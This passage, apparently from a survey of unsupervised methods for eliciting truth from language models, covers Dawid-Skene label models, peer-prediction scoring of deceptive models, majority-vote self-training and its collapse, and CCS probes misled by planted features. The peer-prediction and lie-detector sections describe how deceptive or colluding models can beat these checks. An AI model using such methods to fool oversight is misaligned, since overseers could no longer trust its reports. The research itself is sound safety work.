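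Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the general version of this calculation in 1979. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their aim as estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model gives each judge a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true and reported answer, so a judge can be good at recognising true statements and bad at recognising false ones. They assumed that the judges' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. They estimated the tables with an algorithm that alternates between estimating each judge's reliability from provisional labels and recomputing the probability of each label from those reliabilities.

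According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew at the time whether the data determine the model's probabilities. Later work proved that they do under certain conditions, sometimes using the joint responses of three judges at a time. But such proofs cannot establish which name belongs to which answer, because all K! ways of assigning names to K possible answers fit the data equally well. When K = 2, swapping the two names is the global flip.

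### When judges share a misconception

The independence assumption matters more than the sign. Suppose half of a long list of statements are true, and three judges learned the subject from the same textbook, which is right about 70 percent of the true statements and 70 percent of the false ones. Each judge gives the textbook's answer 90 percent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, and their memory lapses are independent. Any two judges agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 90 percent, but their real accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 percent.

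Another judge is an expert who never read the textbook and is right 95 percent of the time. This expert matches the textbook on 68 percent of the statements and agrees with each of the other judges 64.4 percent of the time.

| Judge | Real accuracy | Accuracy the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three textbook readers | 66% | 90% |
| Expert | 95% | 68% |

The model has recovered the textbook's answers in place of the true ones. This is the correct solution under the model's assumption, because the four judges' responses are independent given the textbook's answer, though not given the true answer, since the three readers tend to be wrong together wherever the textbook is wrong.

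The model weights each vote by log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the judge's inferred accuracy. Each reader gets a weight of 2.2, and the expert, who is the best judge, gets 0.75. The expert therefore cannot change the result even when the readers split two to one. The final labels match the textbook 97 percent of the time and the truth 69 percent of the time. Assuming that most judges beat chance doesn't help, because all four do. Adding more readers of the same textbook would only bring the labels' accuracy closer to 70 percent.

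*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) extends the model to include groups of judges who share a hidden influence, such as the textbook in this example, and notes that the extended model is generally not identifiable. With a single group, for example, the hidden influence could be the truth itself, in which case the model reduces to Dawid and Skene's.

We can sometimes detect that judges share an influence. If we add a second expert like the first, the two experts agree 90.5 percent of the time, while a model that equates the textbook with the truth predicts 56.5 percent. We can then tell from the votes that there are two schools of thought, but not which one is right. The votes would look the same if the textbook were always right and the experts shared a mistaken view of 30 percent of the statements. With a third school whose errors were independent of the other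 two, we could take one judge from each and repeat the three-judge calculation. Such a school may be hard to find among language models, which often learn from overlapping text.

### Paying judges for informative reports

Judges may also misreport what they think. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to prevent this by comparing reports with one another. Paying for plain agreement would be a mistake, because judges who call every statement true always agree. Peer prediction instead pays each reporter for how much the report helps to predict other people's reports. One measure of this is mutual information:

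I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is how often one reporter says x while the other says y, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each gives that answer overall. A reporter who always says "true" scores zero, because p(x, y) then equals p(x)p(y) and every logarithm is zero.

Mutual information doesn't change when a reporter relabels answers one-to-one. Suppose two judges are each 80 percent accurate and half the statements are true. They both say "true" 34 percent of the time, both say "false" 34 percent of the time, and disagree in each direction 16 percent of the time. If one judge swaps "true" and "false", the 34s and 16s trade places. The mutual information is still a sum of the same four terms, so each judge's score stays at 0.096 bits. The score is also the same if both judges reverse their answers.

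Processing an honest opinion in any other way, such as adding noise or merging two answers into one, can't raise the mutual information. So if each report depends only on the reporter's own opinion, reporting that opinion sincerely scores at least as high as any other strategy, but it ties with every one-to-one relabelling. In the textbook example, sincere readers score 0.32 bits with one another, while the expert scores 0.06 bits with each of them.

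The guarantee also fails if the judges can coordinate on something other than their opinions. Suppose both judges ignore the content of the statements and report whether each has an even number of letters. If half the statements do, each judge's report predicts the other's perfectly, and each judge receives a reward of one bit, about ten times the reward for honesty. Comparing reports over many statements doesn't reveal this, because the number of letters varies between statements just as truth does.

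Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, then estimates how probable one participant's answer is, with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer served as the clue receives

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

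where the source is the participant who supplied the clue and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average of this score is the mutual information. ICM looks for similar predictability among the labels of a single model.

Their first theorem assumes that participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, so nobody gains by deviating alone, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. By the argument above, other equilibria can give the same reward, because the participants could all relabel their answers in the same way and the expert could adjust its predictions to match. In practice the expert is a pretrained model that reads ordinary English, so reversed answers are probably harder for it to predict. A second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs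 and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts with representative beliefs. Both theorems treat a deceptive report as a transformation of the participant's own answer, so they don't cover participants who coordinate on an unrelated signal. Qiu, Carroll and Allen acknowledge that collusion needs further work.

In their training experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The answers in these pairs came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them told to deceive, and were scored by an expert with 135 million parameters. Training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

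Weak experts also did surprisingly well at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it depends more on its clues and a misleading clue does more harm.

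But the scores depend on how many members of the group are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, they favoured honesty when one participant was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert was less affected by deception, although its results were mixed with three deceivers. A group that agreed on particular lies beforehand would probably be even harder to detect.

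The scores are also a much weaker guide to correctness than to honesty. Their correlation with whether an answer was right was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen note that correlations between a continuous score and a yes/no outcome tend to be small, but that doesn't explain a negative one. When the scores were averaged by subject, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge, where we would expect shared misconceptions to do more damage.

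### Training on a model's own majority vote

The easiest panel of judges to assemble is one model sampled many times. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on test questions without using the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. If all 64 responses give the same wrong answer, they all earn full reward. They also provide no signal to correct the error, because the usual algorithms compare each response's reward with the average for the same question, and here every reward equals the average.

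Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on the broader MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. A single response from the trained model was also more accurate on average on these benchmarks than the original model's majority vote, so training did more than teach the model to always give its original majority answer.

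Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this to "lucky hits". On AIME 2024, the majority label was initially right for only 37 percent of problems, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers varied, so most of them also differed from the wrong label and correctly received no reward. This doesn't happen with the true-or-false labels that consistency methods usually search for, because when there are only two possible answers, a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

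Taking more samples doesn't help when a model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from the failure of a small sample to reveal which answer is most probable, which more sampling does reduce. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40 percent of the time, a single response is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong 68 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without external supervision, since it can look just as decisive as a right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

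Training then strengthens whichever answer is ahead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if training fully optimised the reward in one round, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the probability p of the majority answer would become

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If the odds double each round, a wrong answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 57, 73 and then 84 percent. Real updates move only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that its probability still converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises that probability. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition.

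The reward is also at its maximum if the model gives the same answer to every question, a worse outcome that we miss if we treat each question separately. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports almost exactly this outcome. With majority-vote training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on held-out problems peaked at roughly double its starting value. On a set of about 17,400 hard problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

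Other experiments also found collapses:

- *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in the accuracy of the vote for three Qwen models trained on the MATH dataset. Its own method, which also uses rephrased questions, stayed stable.
- Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that only models specialised in mathematics improved. Qwen2.5-3B made temporary gains on science questions and collapsed after 500 steps, converging towards a single output.
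- He and colleagues tuned the training settings for stability and still saw a collapse after about 1,000 steps.

In experiments by He and colleagues, training stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. They suggest that a model can settle on answers to a few problems without changing much else. In one test they chose 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, accuracy on two other benchmarks had improved, but none of the majority answers to the 32 problems was correct.

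Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong labels do little damage if they push the model in unrelated directions, because each training step adds up the changes suggested by many problems. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. To test this, they took correct rewards for responses by Qwen3-1.7B-Base, altered some of them, and compared the resulting update with the update from the correct rewards. A score of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Sampling error can push the score slightly above 1.

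| Rewards | Share of rewards that are wrong | Similarity to the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flipped by a shared rule based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flipped by the same rule, more often | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Like the textbook, the length rule makes the errors on different problems push in the same direction. Majority-vote errors on mathematics problems had almost nothing in common, which helps explain the early gains. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to fail where many people hold the same misconception, but they didn't test this.

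Their training runs were short, so the results don't contradict the later collapses. Even after only 20 steps, correct labels had a clear advantage. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5 percent with rewards based on correct labels. Wilson and colleagues also compared the errors in successive updates and found a small shared direction, so the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated ones would.

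## Which consistent feature gets learned in experiments

Majority-vote training strengthens whichever answer a model already gives most often. A search through a model's activations has no such starting point, so something else must determine which of the equally consistent labellings it finds. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues studied this by planting a second feature in the data and checking whether unsupervised methods learned it instead of the right answers.

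Farquhar and colleagues took activations from the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. On these they ran CCS and two standard methods that contain no explicit rule of logic. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, and k-means here sorts data into two clusters. They applied both to the differences uᵢ − vᵢ between the normalised activations of each contrast pair. They used 50 random seeds per method and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

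### Planted words and planted opinions

The simplest test was the one described earlier, with "Banana" and "Shed" added to film reviews. Without the added words, all three methods classified the reviews on Chinchilla well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead separated banana from shed, and so did a substantial number of the CCS probes, with 100 percent accuracy. The other CCS probes differed from these only in their random starting weights. A probe trained with correct labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations did contain information about sentiment.

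The methods did not always learn the added words. In another task, the model chose which of two topics a short text was about. On Chinchilla, the right answer lay along the direction of greatest variance and the added word along the next one. PCA and k-means did well on this task, while CCS found the right answer in some runs and the added word in others. The added words also affected the instruction-tuned T5 less than the other models, although some of its CCS probes still learned them.

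Real prompts are unlikely to end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next added someone's opinion to the prompts. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the original T5, but it had too little effect on the instruction-tuned T5, so they used five.

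Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could just be detecting whether two words match, which is a simpler explanation than their having found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Each text contains two verdicts, Alice's and the answer. If Alice says "positive", the two match in the text that answers "positive" and differ in the other one. If she says "negative", they match in the text that answers "negative". A probe that detects matches therefore gives opposite outputs for the two texts of every pair, and its answers coincide with Alice's verdicts, even if the model represents no opinion at all.

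In the next experiment, the prompts only implied Alice's opinion, so word matching can't explain the result. They showed three examples of Alice choosing between topics. She was right except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism and avoids the word "company". Half of the texts that followed were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on companies, as did all the methods on the instruction-tuned T5.

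Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not replicate this on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes gave the right answer about companies and none consistently gave Alice's answer. They think the most likely reason is model size, since a smaller model may represent Alice's bias less clearly. But when they asked Mistral-7B directly, Alice's examples cut its accuracy on company texts from 96 to 39 percent. The probes therefore recovered right answers that the model itself no longer gave, which is what people hoped unsupervised probing would do.

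### The wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also tried three reasonable wordings of a task with no planted feature, judging answers from TruthfulQA. The default wording asked only whether an answer was true or false. A "literal" version added instructions to take each question literally and not to fall for myths, and a "professor" version presented these as instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the default wording gave the worst accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Differences between wordings were less systematic on the other two models.

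Laurito and colleagues found the TruthfulQA results too noisy to interpret and thought many of its questions were ambiguous. They repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements.

| Accuracy on CommonClaim | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Probe trained with correct labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

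In the last row, a probe trained with labels did equally well under all three wordings, so the activations contained about as much linearly readable information about truth each time. The wording seems to have changed how easily a method without labels could find that information.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) suggests that this sensitivity to wording can be severe in a different kind of probe, one for whether a model recognises a test. To build such a probe, researchers take the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël combined six wordings of the evaluation prompts with six of the ordinary ones. Two directions built from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. For different wordings,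 the similarity was only 0.37. Adding tasks therefore makes the probe more stable but no less dependent on its wording. These probes come from labelled groups of prompts rather than a consistency rule, but the original version of CCS also starts from prompts whose wording someone chose.

### What the contrast pairs contribute

Farquhar and colleagues found that in every case they tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than methods of the same accuracy with independent errors would. We would expect their answers to differ if the consistency constraint were guiding CCS, because PCA has no such constraint. They cite Scott Emmons, who observed in 2023 that standard methods applied to contrast pairs were about 97 to 98 percent as accurate as CCS in the original experiments, where PCA averaged 69.2 percent and CCS 71.2 percent. Emmons concluded that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast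 pairs and that the new loss adds little.

This ratio somewhat overstates how close PCA comes to CCS, because guessing already gives 50 percent accuracy. Above that baseline, PCA gained 19.2 points and CCS gained 21.2, so PCA still achieved 91 percent of CCS's gain.

The similarity is less mysterious than it looks. For a direction θ, let X be the value θ·uᵢ for the "yes" text of a pair and Y the value θ·vᵢ for the "no" text. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

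Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, much like the confidence term in CCS. The last one adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, much like the consistency term. Laurito and colleagues use this expansion to explain why CCS tends to favour salient features, which they define as directions with high variance.

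The following made-up values show how the choice is made in the banana test.

| Direction | "Yes" text | "No" text | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word alone | +2 or −2 | the same | 0 |
| Right answer | +1 or −1 | the opposite | 4 |
| Added word combined with "yes" or "no" | +2 or −2 | the opposite | 16 |

Subtracting one text from the other cancels the direction for the added word alone. The other two directions are equally consistent, and PCA picks the one with more variance. CCS can reach nearly zero loss along either but, as explained earlier, will probably do so sooner along the higher-variance direction.

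The agreement between CCS and PCA is therefore weaker evidence against the consistency rule than it seems, because subtracting the representations of the two texts in a contrast pair already builds in a version of that rule. The agreement is stronger evidence that variance largely determines which feature is learned once the subtraction has removed those that are the same in both texts.

But variance doesn't fully explain which feature gets learned. On Chinchilla, Alice's dislike of companies misled almost half of the CCS probes but not PCA, so salience depends on the method as well as the model.

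### Normalising one cluster at a time

If a distracting feature divides the data into groups, each group can be treated separately. Cluster-Norm, a method from Laurito and colleagues, averages the two activations of each contrast pair, clusters the pairs by these averages, and then normalises the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately within each cluster. If one cluster contains all the prompts ending in "Banana", every "yes" text in it has the same combination of added word and answer, so subtracting their average removes that combination.

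| Planted feature (Mistral-7B) | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Trained with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

These are mostly large improvements, and Cluster-Norm usually helped on the five other models they tried. They also found that Alice's stated opinion misled ordinary CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

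Cluster-Norm removes a distracting feature, but the objective still does not single out one labelling. Suppose the method sorts 600 questions into two clusters of 300. For the reason given earlier for the whole dataset, a linear probe can no longer give the same answer to every question in either cluster. That excludes 2³⁰² − 4 of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings, or about one in 2²⁹⁸. Given enough dimensions, all the others can still reach a loss near zero. The method helps because some of the few labellings it excludes are very salient.

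The method also assumes that the averages used for clustering contain no information about the right answers. If a cluster held only positive reviews, they would all have the same right answer, and the normalisation would remove that information too. Laurito and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold in practice but needs more study. They also say the method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge the model simulates. In the comparison of prompt wordings, the method changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

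### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan and colleagues moved to distractions that resemble known problems with language models, and tested more methods. For the experiments with salient features they used Llama 3.1 8B, without letting it reason before answering. They tried three kinds of method:

- Prompting, including "bootstrapped" prompting, the repeated self-labelling described earlier as a simpler alternative to ICM.
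- Unsupervised probes, namely CCS, PCA and probes with random weights.
- Easy-to-hard probes, which they trained on a simple dataset with correct labels about which of two numbers is larger.

They also measured how well prompting and probes did with correct labels for the task itself. They took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified problems, and chose whichever reading of each probe scored higher. Both choices favoured the unsupervised probes and required known answers.

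The first dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K school maths problem, and the task is to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues added one of three features to a solution chosen at random.

| Feature | What they changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt says that a professor gave the same answer as the chosen solution | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points |
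| Punctuation | The chosen solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

They suggest that agreement with the professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That is plausible, but they infer this salience from the same drop in accuracy it is supposed to explain. A professor's opinion is also usually good evidence, and the prompt does not indicate that this professor is right only half the time, so the model's reliance on it may have been reasonable.

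Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA in the sycophancy test. This may be because the professor names a different number in each problem, so the prompts may not share a phrase to cluster them by.

The next two datasets contain real text with two competing features and nothing planted. LIAR consists of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly tracked political leaning. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes, described below, still tracked political leaning more closely than correctness, including the probe trained on correct labels about numbers.

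Canavan and colleagues used unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods to label whether comments in Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites, were sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

The political result probably has more than one cause. A model with 8 billion parameters may be unable to determine whether many of the statements are true, especially without reasoning, while a statement's political leaning is often obvious from its topic. A larger model might do better, but the same imbalance would probably recur on questions near the limits of its knowledge.

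Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in the maths training data. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every solution was correct. This was expected, because the right label is then always "true" and normalisation excludes constant labellings, so the probes should learn little about truth. But they did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when every solution was wrong, even though the right label is constant there too. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it. Perhaps some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, which would give the probes something to learn from.

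### Confident labels for questions without answers

To test methods on questions with no correct answer, Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and mixed maths solutions with political claims that are matters of value, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and the political claims in between.

They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. If G is the set of maths scores and P the set of political scores, with averages μ_G and μ_P, then

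relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

This approaches 1 when the political scores cluster near the average maths score, and is 0.5 when the two sets have the same distribution. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6. When the averages are equal, a value below 0.6 means the political scores are spread more than four-fifths as widely as the maths scores. Some of these methods still ranked a random correct maths solution above a random incorrect one more than 80 percent of the time.

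The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, presumably because that was the most prominent difference in the data. Bootstrapped prompting, according to the summary by Canavan and colleagues, classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing such different questions is unrealistic. But the mixture is not the only cause of the overconfidence, at least for CCS, because its confidence term penalises an output of 0.5 even when 0.5 is the appropriate answer.

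### Combining probes and adding easy labels

If unsupervised methods find several salient features, one of them may be truth even if the most salient one is not. Canavan and colleagues tried to use this by combining 128 or 256 probes, either random probes or the leading PCA directions, with weights set in two ways.

In consensus weighting, probes join a group one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current group on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops probes with opposite signs from cancelling each other out, but it can't correct a shared tendency to learn the wrong feature, because it only compares the probes with one another.

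The other way uses the labelled comparisons of numbers, giving each probe a weight that grows exponentially with its performance on them. A probe that ranks a true comparison above a false one 90 percent of the time gets about 20 times the weight of one that does so 60 percent of the time. This method uses known answers, but only to easy questions. A simpler method trains a probe on the sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones.

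These combinations sometimes did better than the original methods, but none did so reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes followed factual correctness on LIAR, where every other method followed politics. However, they did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels was worse at maths than some other methods.

Canavan and colleagues also rescaled the probes to have equal variance, to keep high-variance directions from dominating the ensemble. This worsened performance on the sycophancy problems. High variance therefore doesn't always indicate a distraction, and a method that ignores it could lose useful information about the right answer.

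### Choosing a feature by naming it

Asking for factual correctness was not enough to get it on LIAR, but the prompt has much more influence in other settings. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label survey questions as people from a given country or with a given political affiliation would answer them. They gave these labels to Llama-3.1-70B as examples and tested it on new questions. It predicted the most common answer in each country 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent when the examples had the correct labels. For political affiliations, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 percent.

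This is a success for representing different groups. It also shows the tie between coherent labellings on real data, because the same objective returned one set of answers for Democrats and another for Republicans. Mahbub and colleagues found that using examples with equally accurate but less coherent labels gave results about eight points worse on both surveys. Coherence therefore helped the model generalise a group's views, whether or not those views were correct.

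The prompt can only select a concept that the model already has and connects with the prompt's wording. Examples labelled by ICM helped substantially for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and reduced accuracy for Brazil. In Wen and colleagues' poem test, the prompt never mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance.

### From planted features to ordinary data

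Experiments with planted features show that a method can learn a feature other than truth, but they don't show how often this happens when nothing is planted. Each prompt contains either "Banana" or "Shed", and the two words split the data into equal groups that are unrelated to the right answer. Features of ordinary text are usually less regular, and many are correlated with truth.

When a probe learns the wrong feature, the mistake is harder to notice if that feature correlates with truth. A probe that perfectly follows another feature is right exactly as often as that feature agrees with the truth. For random words this is 50 percent, so the failure is obvious. But suppose common opinion is right on 900 of 1,000 questions. A probe that follows common opinion scores 90 percent, and so does a probe that tracks truth but makes random errors on a tenth of all questions. Overall accuracy can't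 distinguish the two, and it can't be measured at all without labels. The probes differ on the 100 questions where common opinion is wrong. The one that tracks truth should get about 90 of these right, while the one that follows common opinion gets none.

Researchers therefore need data on which the candidate features give different answers to find out which one a probe follows, and they usually have to construct it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception. In ordinary answers, true statements also tend to be likely and to follow instructions. One of the paper's three tests separates truth from following instructions by requesting a sum with the answer in square brackets, then offering the correct number in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The other two reverse the usual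 relation between truth and likelihood, and between truth and the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each probe failed at least one test. The paper did not test consistency objectives, but the features it identifies are natural candidates for what an unsupervised probe might find in ordinary data.

Which answers a direction classes as factual can also depend on the preceding conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used labelled questions to find a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious. The direction still worked for general science questions, but it reversed for questions about the model's consciousness, classing as factual the answers it had previously classed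 as non-factual. The reversal was much weaker when the context was clearly labelled as science fiction. A test could miss this reversal if it used only short, isolated questions, or if it used long conversations but asked only about unrelated facts.

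## Breaking the tie with trusted labels and observed outcomes

Researchers could tell that a probe had learned a random word or a political leaning only because they already had the right answers. A method could use a few such answers as anchors. The number it needs depends on how many labellings still fit the constraints and how often the false ones give wrong answers.

### How many checked answers are enough?

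Suppose K candidate labellings remain, one of them is the truth, and each of the others is wrong on at least a fraction d of the questions. We draw m questions at random, look up the answers and discard every candidate that gets any of them wrong. A false candidate gets a random question right with probability at most 1 − d, so it survives all m checks with probability at most

(1 − d)ᵐ ≤ e^(−dm)

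There are fewer than K false candidates, so the probability that at least one survives is below K × e^(−dm). To keep this below a chosen risk ε, it is enough to check

m = (ln K + ln(1/ε)) / d

answers. For 1,000 candidates, d = 0.1 and a risk of 1 percent, this is (6.9 + 4.6)/0.1, or about 115. The table gives the number for other cases at the same risk.

| Candidates | Each false one is wrong on at least 10% of questions | Each false one is wrong on at least 1% |
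|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 530 |
| 8 | 67 | 668 |
| 1,000 | 115 | 1,151 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 185 | 1,847 |
| 2³⁰⁰ | 2,125 | 21,255 |

The number of candidates, K, has little effect on how many checks are needed, because only its logarithm enters the formula. At d = 0.1, doubling K adds about seven checks. The error rate, d, matters much more, since a rival that is wrong a tenth as often takes ten times as many checks to rule out. The global flip is wrong on every answer, so a single check rules it out.

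Fewer checks are enough if we can choose the questions. Any two candidates disagree on some question, and checking that question eliminates one of them. In the best case, every check halves the list, and ten checks reduce 1,000 candidates to one. However, the questions on which the candidates disagree may be ones that nobody can check.

Consistency still helps here by keeping K small. If every labelling of the questions remained possible, we could learn nothing about the unchecked questions from a checked answer.

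The calculation assumes that one candidate is entirely correct, but no real probe is. In practice, we would keep the candidate with the best record instead of discarding every candidate that makes a mistake. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 ln(2K/ε)/0.1² checks are enough to be 99 percent sure that its accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best available. For 1,000 candidates, that is about 2,440 checks in the worst case, and fewer will often do.

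Checked answers select for truth rather than for what the model believes, so they are more useful for getting correct answers than for building a lie detector. We can't simply label the model's beliefs instead because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, no well-defined procedure exists for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we know or think it knows.

### How many truth-like features does a model have?

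Burns expected K to be small. A language model benefits from representing whether an answer to an arbitrary question is true and whether people would call it true. It rarely benefits from representing whether a particular celebrity would agree, unless the prompt mentions that person. Burns therefore thought that one could list the candidates by running CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature unrelated to the earlier ones. Burns usually imagined that choosing among them would then take one to three bits of information, enough for two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024, would probably be manageable.

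Burns also hoped to make this choice without labels. On a question that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50 percent, while a feature for the model's own belief should be confident. But people can be confident and wrong, for example when someone has deceived them. Burns's answer was to pick questions on which people clearly have no opinion. That might expose a feature that tracks ordinary human opinion, but not one that tracks a character with firm views on everything.

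Huben objected in 2022 that language models are good at role play, so they may have truth-like features for hundreds of viewpoints that overlap in complicated ways. Farquhar and colleagues also expect many such features, arguing that representing the beliefs associated with different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

A model could in principle have a very large number of truth-like features. Suppose it stores n unrelated facts, each along its own direction, with +1 for a text that asserts the fact and −1 for a text that denies it. A probe can add these directions with any combination of plus and minus signs and still give opposite outputs for the two texts of every contrast pair, so there are 2ⁿ truth-like features. A real model probably doesn't store facts so separately, but it may well store groups of facts that people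 tend to accept or reject together.

Later evidence leans towards the critics, though none of it counts the features directly. Roger's estimate of at least 20 bits, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, is based on combinations of the 20 accurate directions described earlier. Choosing a single direction would take only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, but choosing which of the 20 to include takes 20 bits, because there are 2²⁰ possible combinations. But when Roger ran CCS ten times on a single dataset from different random starts, it found roughly the same direction every time, so one feature can evidently stand out even where many others would also work.

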